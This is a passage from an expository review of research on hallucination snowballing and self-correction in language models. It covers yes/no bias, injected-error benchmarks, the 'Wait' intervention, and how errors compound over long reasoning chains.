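The last column averages the three sets, but results vary widely between them. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected 97 percent of the false flights it had stated but only 37 percent of the false factors.

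### Answers that need more than one step

According to Zhang and colleagues, the first word was wrong so often because a model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has to reach its answer in the computation for a single token. They cite a theoretical result that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only a limited class of problems in one such step. Finding a route through a network of flights lies outside that class unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A model that must answer such questions immediately will sometimes answer wrongly, and it then has to justify the wrong answer.

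The argument is strongest for flights. For primes, the paper shows only that a one-step method would imply a method that needs very little memory, which is not a contradiction. The theory also concerns problems above a certain size, and a model could in principle memorize the about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The theorem does not cover the senator questions, which call for a search through remembered facts, or the Merrow question, where no amount of computation would produce her university.

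If the errors come from answering too soon, the model should do better when it reasons first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-3.5's average error rate from 60 to 9 percent and GPT-4's from 83 to 4 percent. Both got every senator question right. Llama-2-70B-chat's average error rate stayed at 67 percent, and it did much worse on primes.

The models still made some errors when they reasoned before answering, and they built on those errors. In one chain of thought, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two, and then named a third that did not exist. In a separate session, it correctly stated that this flight was not on the list. GPT-4 rejected the false claims supporting 55 of the 58 answers it still got wrong.

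Step-by-step prompting also helped less when Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 60 percent of these and GPT-4 on 57 percent. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had again committed to an answer too early, this time inside the chain of thought.

Changing how the program picks tokens helped little. Sampling more randomly left the error rates about as high. With Llama-2-70B-chat, the researchers also tried beam search, which keeps several partial replies and extends the most probable ones. They kept ten, so a reply that opened with the right answer could in theory overtake one that opened with the wrong answer. Errors on primes fell from 50 to 35 percent, but errors on senators rose from 53 to 73 percent, and the average error rate did not change.

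### A preference for "yes" or "no"

Within each of the three sets, every question has the same correct answer, so a model that favored the other answer would look incompetent without having attempted the problem. Another test of GPT-4 in 2023 had the same flaw. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the model 500 primes and asked whether each was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that it was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

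Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested GPT-4 on both prime and composite numbers in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts over Time*. It scored 84 percent in March and 51 percent, close to chance, in June. The March score suggests some ability to tell the two apart. The earlier critique may not have detected this ability because its test excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognize as not prime.

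In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a wrong answer is "no" in the prime set and "yes" in the other two. GPT-4 was wrong more than half the time on all three, so a general bias toward one word can't explain the results. But a model could have a different bias for each type of question, saying "no" to "Is this number prime?" and "yes" to "Was there ever a senator who...?" The error rates are therefore poor measures of ability and don't show that the difficulty of the problem caused the errors.

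The snowballing itself survives this objection. Even if GPT-4 called 9677 composite out of habit, it went on to invent a factorization to match.

A more serious problem is that the check in the new session has the same weakness. A false factor never divides the number, so the correct answer to "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" is always "no", and a model biased toward "no" would appear to recognize its mistakes. Between spring 2023 and March 2024, the share of primes that GPT-3.5 called composite rose from 68 to 95 percent, and the share of its false factors that it rejected rose from 37 to 99 percent. The model may have become better at division, but a growing bias toward "no" would produce both changes. Asking the same questions about true factors would distinguish these explanations. The senator check is less affected by this problem because the researchers also asked whether the senator had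 represented the state, and the correct answer was often "yes".

The new session removes the earlier "Yes" or "No", but it also replaces an open task with a narrow one. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than explaining why 9677 is composite, just as judging a statement is generally easier than producing a true one. Some of the rejected claims may reflect only this difference in difficulty rather than a pull toward consistency.

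### Evidence from small models

Zhang and colleagues tested no small models. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large set of hallucination tests, put the same 1,500 questions to 14 models, seven of which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Those seven scored between 0.39 (RedPajama 3B) and 0.89 (Llama 3 8B) on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more false content. GPT-4 scored 0.86.

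These scores also depend on whether a model tends to answer "yes" or "no". A model that always said "no" would score about 0.33, since it would be wrong only on the primes, and one that always said "yes" would score about 0.67. The smallest model has the best (lowest) score, but it is close to 0.33 and so may reflect a habit of saying "no". A model can score near 0.9 only by giving both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers.

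Ravichander and colleagues did not ask the models about their supporting claims in a separate session, so the results do not show how much of the false support was snowballed. They also examined 500 cases in which models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, named the wrong college for a senator. For the Llama models, the right college often appeared in a large web collection of the kind used in training. Missing data is therefore unlikely to explain many of these errors, although a small model may have seen the fact and failed to store it.

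The table shows how often a claim in Chakrabarti's long answers was unsupported, depending on whether the claim just before it was supported. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics on which a model got everything wrong.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
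| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points |

Chakrabarti divides the error rate after a false claim by the error rate after a supported one, and concludes that larger models snowball faster because this ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.71. But the difference between the two rates in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Over that range, the ratio rises mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model has little room to get worse after a false claim because it is wrong about three times in four anyway.

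Two neighboring claims can both be false only because they concern the same poorly known part of a subject. To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti intervened in the text between a false claim and the next one. A larger model scored the small model's candidate tokens, and the program lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models differed unusually strongly. This prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims across six models, five of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The text between two claims therefore affects whether the second is false. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's greater factual accuracy, even though the method holds the average disagreement between the models constant.

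By the second false claim, the model's own uncertainty is also harder to see. A common way to detect invention is to sample a claim several times and measure how much the meaning varies. In the four Qwen3 models, this variation was about 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that came directly after another false claim than for the first in a run. A checker that relied on it would find the original invention more easily than the claims that followed. (The wider tendency of models to make more errors when their context contains their own errors is known as self-conditioning.)

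### An explanation from word associations

Zhang and colleagues explain snowballing by a pull toward consistency. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a simpler mechanism, in which certain combinations of words in the context make certain words in the output more likely, whatever the sentences mean. They define the strength of the association between a piece of input s and a piece of output o as

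**Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]**

If "1477" appears in one reply in 10,000 overall but in one in 20 when the input mentions Uppsala, the ratio is 500 and Ψ is about 6.2. The pieces of s need not be next to each other. If the associations act independently, the log-probability of an output is its ordinary value plus the sum of all the associations the input triggers. The model hallucinates when the associations leading to a false output outweigh those leading to the true one.

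On this account, a false statement in the context just adds another association that makes false output more likely. "Uppsala" makes "1477" more likely, and together with "botanist" it might also lead the model to mention Linnaeus, who taught there. The model could then write that Merrow studied under one of Linnaeus's pupils, without any process that checks the new claim against the old one.

In one example, OLMo 7B had to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be right, but the model tended toward Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely, apparently because he wrote songs for that film. The added sentence is not evidence that the singer is Elton John, and the word "never" made no obvious difference.

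To test the account more widely, Sun and colleagues searched each prompt for trigger words, the words most strongly associated with a given hallucination. They kept these words, which made up half of the prompt, and replaced the rest with random or machine-written text. OLMo 7B still produced the same hallucination 42.5 percent of the time on average, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so 46.5 percent of the time. When the best of the older methods chose the words, the figures were 27.5 and 19.8 percent. For OLMo, whose training data are public, how often a hallucination recurred correlated at 0.72 with how often its words appeared with the trigger words in those data.

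This is good evidence that associations cause many hallucinations in a small model. It is weaker evidence about snowballing, because the triggers came from the user's prompt rather than the model's own earlier claims. Sun and colleagues present their explanation of snowballing as an intuition. Independence is also a strong assumption, because words such as "not" should change the effect of the words around them.

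One could test the two explanations on the Merrow question by adding "She never studied at Uppsala" to the context and asking when her university was founded. If associations produce the answer, 1477 should become more likely, whereas a model that kept its claims consistent would avoid 1477.

### Invented sources and invented support

In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can build on a false claim once it is in the context. In a citation-driven hallucination, the model keeps relying on a made-up source, even an implausible one. In a content-based hallucination, it states something false and then supports it with further reasoning or detail of its own. For example, a model that wrote "According to the Royal Society, Merrow studied at Uppsala" and then treated the claim as settled would be producing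 a citation-driven hallucination. If it added that she had moved to Sweden to work on mosses, the hallucination would be content-based.

Mao and colleagues collected about 82,000 false claims and gave them to three models, either alone or with a made-up citation. They chose the cited source at random or matched it to the subject. The table shows the share of replies that the judge model, GPT-4.1, labeled hallucinated.

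| Model | Claim alone | With a random source | With a matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

The figures do not separate the two types, but the printed replies contain both. When Falcon-7B was told that MIT Technology Review had shown Barack Obama to be the 1997 winner of Miss Teen USA, it replied that he was 12 at the time and that the magazine's results confirmed it. When it was told that Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team, according to The Wall Street Journal, it wrote that they had started out as a baseball team named the New Yardbirds. It had correctly called them a rock band when no source was attached.

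Mao and colleagues write that smaller models are especially prone to accept such citations, but their figures only partly support this. The two 7-billion-parameter models hallucinated more often on claims without a citation, but adding a citation made the most difference to GPT-4o-mini, which they treat as the largest of the three.

The comparison between random and matching sources is also uncertain. The judge had no internet access and was right only 75 percent of the time on a separate test. In one case it accepted a plausible but false citation of The Wall Street Journal. If it did this often, it would have missed more hallucinations when the source matched the subject, which could explain the lower figures in the last column.

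In these tests the false claim came from the user, whereas the Merrow model generated its own. The rates may not apply to the Merrow model, because models tend to correct an error attributed to the user more often than the same error in their own output. This gap is known as the self-correction blind spot.

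## Why the model does not correct its own claim

The third factor in the product is P(not withdrawn, given used). After writing "The answer is 1477", a model could still add that it has no record of a botanist named Ada Merrow. If it doesn't, it may lack the knowledge that would show the claim to be baseless, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. A model that lacks the knowledge needs more memory or a source to consult, while one that has it may need only a different prompt or some extra training.

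Either explanation could account for an uncorrected error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tried to tell them apart by giving models the same error twice, once as the user's and once as their own.

### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Experimenters can write a sentence into the model's turn and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. A mistake inserted this way is called an injected error.

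In Tsui's simplest example, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1. When the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3", the model ends its turn without comment. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies that the answer is actually 2. The model can therefore do the sum, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the error in its own turn uncorrected.

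The self-correction blind spot puts a number on this gap:

**blind spot = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's turn) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)**

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer 80 percent of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28 percent of the time when it is in the model's own turn. The blind spot is then 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 0.65. A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally often wherever the error appears, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The formula also sets the blind spot to 0 if the model never recovers from the user's errors.

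Tsui built three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions about sums, letters of the alphabet and which of two numbers is larger, each with a wrong answer attached. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school math problems, each with a worked solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems, with solutions containing mistakes a language model made on its own. Across 14 open models, none running as a reasoning model, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent.

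Three of the 14 had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The table gives the results for which Tsui reports both accuracies.

| Model | Dataset | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivial questions | 80% | 14% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School math | 65% | 2% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harder problems | 18% | 2% | 0.89 |
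| Qwen2.5 7B | Trivial questions | 68% | 56% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School math | 90% | 19% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harder problems | 58% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2 7B | Harder problems | 66% | 6% | 0.91 |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even where it explains few of the failures. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 0.89, but it reached the correct answer only 18 percent of the time when the error was the user's. If it corrected its own errors as often as the user's, it would still get 82 percent of those problems wrong.

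Larger models did not reliably recover more often. Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 56 percent of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) recovered from 4 percent and Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, from less than 1 percent. The effect also appears outside mathematics. On a task that involved tracking objects that people swapped, Llama 3.1 8B was right 25 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 7 percent when it was in the model's own turn.

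The two versions differ in their position in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made the error. After a user's message, the model has to start a reply, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, it usually stops. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position. A model can also reach the correct answer in a new turn by solving the problem again, without noticing the error. That is nearly as good as a correction in arithmetic, but a second attempt at the Merrow question would probably produce a different university.

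### Training text without corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Hold on", in eight training datasets. In the five ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the median example had none and the 95th percentile was 1. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

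To test whether the data cause the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Less than 2 percent of the examples were about mathematics.

| Dataset | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 80% → 68% | 14% → 62% | 0.83 → 0.09 |
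| School math | 65% → 56% | 2% → 36% | 0.97 → 0.35 |
| Harder problems | 18% → 30% | 2% → 23% | 0.89 → 0.21 |

The average blind spot fell by 76 percent, partly because the model became worse at handling the user's errors. On the trivial questions, the new blind spot was 0.09, but it would have been 0.22 if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 80 percent. Most of the improvement is still real, because accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose on all three datasets. The examples contained little mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering.

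DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model trained on text written by a larger reasoning model, shows a similar change. Its blind spots were 0.49, 0.13 and close to zero on the three datasets.

These tests all use injected errors, and a model that learns to correct those may not correct its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of thought and trained several models to recognize and fix them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. Their own errors differed from the artificial ones, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. Tsui's training examples came from a reasoning model's actual output, which may explain why they worked better, but Tsui did not test the fine-tuned model on its own errors.

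### Steering and the word "Wait"

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each school math problem, Tsui recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two states is a direction that represents whose turn the text is in. Subtracting this direction while the model processes an error in its own turn should make the model treat the error more like one in the user's message.

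Subtracting this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers on school math from 2 percent to 26 percent at moderate strength and 31 percent at the highest strength. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it between 2 and 3 percent. Qwen2.5 7B went from 19 to 61 percent at the highest strength. The same direction also helped on the harder problems, though less. It had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the trivial questions, where the blind spot was already small. The models' internal record of whose turn it is therefore affects whether they correct an error. But even with the strongest steering, both models stayed well below the 65 and 90 percent they reached when the error was actually in the user's message.

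Tsui got better results with a much simpler intervention, adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and letting the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average across the 14 models. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Dataset | Error in model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
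| School math | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder problems | 20% | 50% | 62% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait". "Wait" probably helps because, in ordinary text, it often introduces a second thought after a statement. Adding it hardly moved the two small models' internal states along the direction Tsui had used for steering, so it seems to work differently.

On the harder problems, "Wait" raised Llama 3.1 8B from 2 to 19 percent, about the same as when the error was the user's. It raised Qwen2.5 7B from 14 to 44 percent and Qwen2 7B from 6 to 32 percent. "Wait" can prompt a small model to try again, but it doesn't supply anything the model has not learned. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

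In the Merrow answer, the model could write "Wait" right after "She studied at Uppsala University." It might then continue with "I can't find any record of her" or "it was Lund." Both would count as second thoughts, but only the first would remove the invention.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, question how much the word "Wait" matters. They placed a wrong intermediate claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. With this repetition, the share of replies that named and rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning instead raised the share by only 7 points. A user message that began with "Wait" usually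 did no better than one without it.

That last result does not contradict Tsui's. Chen and colleagues put "Wait" before the claim in the user's message, where the model was already likely to challenge the claim. Tsui put "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, where it worked without a change of speaker.

Their study shows that rejecting an error is separate from getting the right answer. The models often worked out the correct final answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and attributing the claim to someone else made no significant difference to the final answers. A model can make up for a wrong sum by recalculating, but recalculating can't make up for an invented fact. The smallest model had 12 billion parameters, each combination used only 30 problems, and all the problems were in mathematics or logic, so the size of the effect in small models answering factual questions is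 unknown.

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's. For factual errors, Llama 3.1 8B then reached the correct answer in only 10.8 percent of cases (about 14 of 130), and Qwen2.5 7B in 5.3 percent (about 4 of 76). For mathematical errors, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so in 4.3 to 9.9 percent of cases.

These figures are far below the 65 percent that Llama 3.1 8B reached on school math problems with injected errors, largely because Tsui could inject errors into any problem, including many that the model could solve, while a model's own errors appear only in problems that it got wrong. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5 percent as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

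Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had enough knowledge to catch. The true share could be slightly lower, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, which could matter when Qwen2.5 7B had only four successes among its factual errors. It could also be higher, because the test counts only correct answers, so a model that could recognize a claim as doubtful but couldn't replace it would fail. Still, when a small model gets a fact wrong, it probably fails to correct itself because its knowledge is missing or unreliable far more often than one would infer from the 64.5 percent.

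A weaker model can correct a larger share of its own errors than a stronger one. Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared large models on math problems. GPT-3.5 solved 66 percent of the problems and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94 percent and corrected only 16.7 percent. According to Li, a stronger model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to fix. If this also applies to small models, they may correct careless slips fairly easily, but this would not help them with facts they never learned.

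In the snowballing experiments, GPT-3.5 rejected 67 percent of its own false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. These rates may be higher than the low figures above because Zhang and colleagues designed their questions so that the supporting claims would be easy to check, and the models only had to reject those claims, not find the right answer to the original problem. Both models were also much larger than the ones Tsui tested on their own errors.

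A check that catches many snowballed claims could still miss the invented fact that started them. If a model wrote that Uppsala was founded in 1477 "by the French king Napoleon", it could probably reject the addition when asked about it alone, because it has learned a lot about Napoleon. But it has learned nothing about where Merrow studied, so it has no basis for rejecting an invented answer.

### Noticing an error without knowing the answer

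A model can withdraw a wrong answer without knowing the right one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately. Qwen2.5 7B answered 3,500 trivia questions, 58.5 percent of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and lastly asked for the correct answer.

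The model rejected 49.6 percent of its wrong answers and only 5 percent of its correct ones. It changed about half of its wrong answers, but only 27.4 percent of the changed answers became correct, so it corrected about 14 percent of its errors. Deleting every answer the model rejected would have removed about half of the errors, along with 5 percent of the correct answers.

This is considerably better than Tsui's results for factual errors. The trivia questions needed only short answers about fairly well-known things, and the model judged one answer at a time. Asking the model directly to check an answer also matters, because nobody does that in the middle of a chain of thought.

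Kumaran and colleagues found that they could largely predict the model's judgment of its answer before asking for it. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the line break directly after the answer. Given one wrong answer that the model would later reject and one that it would accept, the classifier ranked them correctly about 92 percent of the time. The line break came before the request to check, so the request can't have produced the signal. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore carry usable information about an error at the point where a chain of thought would continue.

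There is similar evidence for errors that come from the user. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined routine requests that contained a factual error. The model's internal states were almost identical whether it corrected the error or just did the task, and its uncertainty also matched. The paper concludes that the model detects the error even when it doesn't correct it, and that the task prevents the correction. The near-identical states are weak evidence for this conclusion, since a small difference in internal states can change the output, but the matched uncertainty also supports it.

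Whether a model has the knowledge to detect an error depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught made-up facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures an invented disease. Throughout training, the researchers tested whether the models could name the cure and judge whether a proposed cure was correct.

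All eight models learned to judge proposed answers before they learned to produce the right ones. For a while, they judged well above chance but almost never gave the right answer themselves. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap between the two abilities at the end of training. When the researchers later trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. With too little exposure, the models could neither judge the answers nor produce them.

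Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but they accepted both the old and the new answers as correct. A model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, even on a subject the model was trained on.

These results suggest three cases for botanists. For a famous botanist, a small model can usually name the university and would reject a wrong one. For a botanist who appeared in a modest number of documents, it might write "Uppsala" and still be able to recognize that as wrong, so a prompt such as "Wait" could help. For a botanist who appeared once or twice, and for Merrow, it can neither name the university nor recognize a wrong one.

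The only useful check on the Merrow claim is whether the model has any information about her. Ferrando and colleagues found a signal for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 that could in principle support this check, because the signal doesn't depend on knowing her university. Tsui's benchmark would not detect such a check, because it counts only correct answers and there is no correct answer about Merrow.

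### Small models as judges of factual text

If the blind spot were the main obstacle, small models should be good at finding errors in text someone else wrote. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 answers from a Reddit forum where people with scientific training answer questions. A language model made each answer false but plausible-sounding by negating a statement or replacing a term. In one case, it changed "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a sentence about copying errors during cell division. Human annotators then checked that each changed answer was coherent and false.

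The models had to judge whether an answer contained an error, locate it, and restore the original term once the researchers had marked the false one.

| Model | Judged correctly | Located a replaced term | Restored the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 8% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 46% | 24% |
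| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 47% | 28% |

Guessing would score about 50 percent in the first column, so the three smallest models could hardly tell a true answer from a false one. The last column is a somewhat strict measure because it counts only exact matches with the original wording. But the models with 1 to 3 billion parameters restored almost nothing, even when they no longer had to find the error.

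When models marked the wrong passage, 61 percent of their choices had nothing to do with the error. They often picked a technical term or a name that stood out. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have the same weakness, since the share fell only from 67 percent at 1 billion parameters to 61 percent at 70 billion. But that share covers only wrong choices, and larger models made fewer of them in some tasks. Within the Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher than the 1-billion-parameter model on everything except one score for comparing two answers side by side.

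Gemma 3 4B's score for judging answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52 when the researchers added worked examples and asked the model to write out a chain of thought before judging.

The models did not make the errors in this test themselves, so the blind spot can't explain the poor results. The questions are harder than everyday ones, and a small model might do better with familiar subjects. *Better Together* (Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues, 2025) used simpler claims, and the results were better but still unreliable. Each of its 1,000 sentences joined a true claim and a false one with the word "while". One sentence, for example, was about visitors to the Taj Mahal and the producer of the film *Reds*. Five open models that the paper classes as small, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Osiris, had to find the false claims.

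With one prompt, a model called Ministral caught 99 percent of the false claims, but only 53 percent of the claims it flagged were false. Flagging every claim would have given 50 percent. Most of the models did better when prompted to rewrite the sentence without errors than when prompted to mark the errors. With the rewriting prompt, Ministral caught 56 percent of the false claims, and 81 percent of the claims it flagged were false. It classified 72 percent of all claims correctly, and a majority vote over three of its prompts raised this to 75 percent.

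Kletz and colleagues also wrote 100 harder sentences by hand, combining the two claims more naturally. The best model, Mistral, handled both claims correctly in 48 of them. A DeepSeek model correctly handled 84 percent of the sentences in which both claims were true but only 8 percent of those in which exactly one was false, apparently because it seldom changed anything.

The scoring could reward a model for replacing one false claim with another. In one test sentence, Led Zeppelin had formed in Alaska, and a model received full credit for changing this to Birmingham, although the band formed in London. A later step could then use the new false claim as its premise.

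## How one false step affects a long chain of steps

The Merrow answer has three sentences, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of steps before it answers. A longer chain gives the model more chances to make an error, and an early error can affect more later steps.

### If every step were equally reliable

The simplest model of a long chain assumes that each step is right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that one error ruins the result. The probability of getting t steps right in a row is then

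**pᵗ**

and the number of steps a model completes without error half the time is

**ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps without an error | 50 steps without an error | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |

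When accuracy is high, the horizon length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. A model that scores 98 percent on single steps would have a horizon of about 34 steps, and one that scores 99 percent would have a horizon of about 69, even though their scores are almost equal.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that reliability depends on a handful of decision points, such as "Uppsala" in the Merrow answer, because most tokens, such as "She", hardly matter. They are replying to people who count every token as a step in the formula and conclude that long outputs must fail. If all 500 tokens in a reply had to be right, and each was right 99 percent of the time, the whole reply would be right 0.7 percent of the time. If only five tokens mattered, and each was right 90 percent of the time, the figure would be 59 percent.

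This corrects the number of steps, but it leaves open whether an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no stored knowledge and no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

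The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all with reasoning off. Every model except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain an error.

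Accuracy on the first turn is too high to be a fair baseline, because adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. But accuracy on individual turns also kept falling as the runs went on, while the simple formula assumes it stays constant. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though their extra knowledge was no help in the task.

The models could look up words and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did either task alone. They made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total. Some of the small models' mistakes were formatting errors. Qwen3 8B often wrote out the whole sum where only the answer belonged, which the researchers counted as an error.

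A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model wrote 67 instead of 57 and the next word was worth 10, a reply of 77 counted as correct. The falling accuracy therefore reflects new errors, not an old error carried forward.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

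Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone does some harm. With the history kept at the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its context. A history full of wrong totals resembles a set of examples with wrong totals, and the model continues the pattern.

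On error-free histories, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But their accuracy also dropped when the history contained errors. According to one figure caption in the paper, self-conditioning increases with size. That claim is harder to judge, because a model that is nearly perfect on an error-free history has more accuracy to lose.

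Self-conditioning needs an error in the context, so it can't make the first error come sooner and only affects the steps that follow. The effect makes no difference if a single error ruins the task, but it matters a great deal in a long answer whose reader relies on many separate claims.

Turning on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. The researchers read the chains of thought and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals. The dictionary and the list of words were still in the context, so a model could work from those.

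An ordinary chain of thought did not protect the Gemma 3 models. This result is less certain because the researchers had to use a program to generate the flawed reasoning in the history, and they note that this is hard to do realistically. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

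Sinha and colleagues also tried giving Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it was given, the more steps it completed. This works for a running total because the latest total is all the next step needs from the history, but shortening the history cannot correct that total if it is already wrong. *LEAD* (2026) compared cutting the context with splitting a task into isolated steps, and attributed most of the gain in reliability to the isolation.

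### A formula for errors carried in the context

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a simple formula for this kind of build-up. Let qₜ be the probability of an error at step t, and let q̄ be that probability when all earlier steps are right. If each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the probability of a later one, then

**qₜ ≈ q̄ + c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)**

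Under this rule, the error probability at each step is 1 + c times the probability at the step before, which gives

**qₜ ≈ q̄ × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹**

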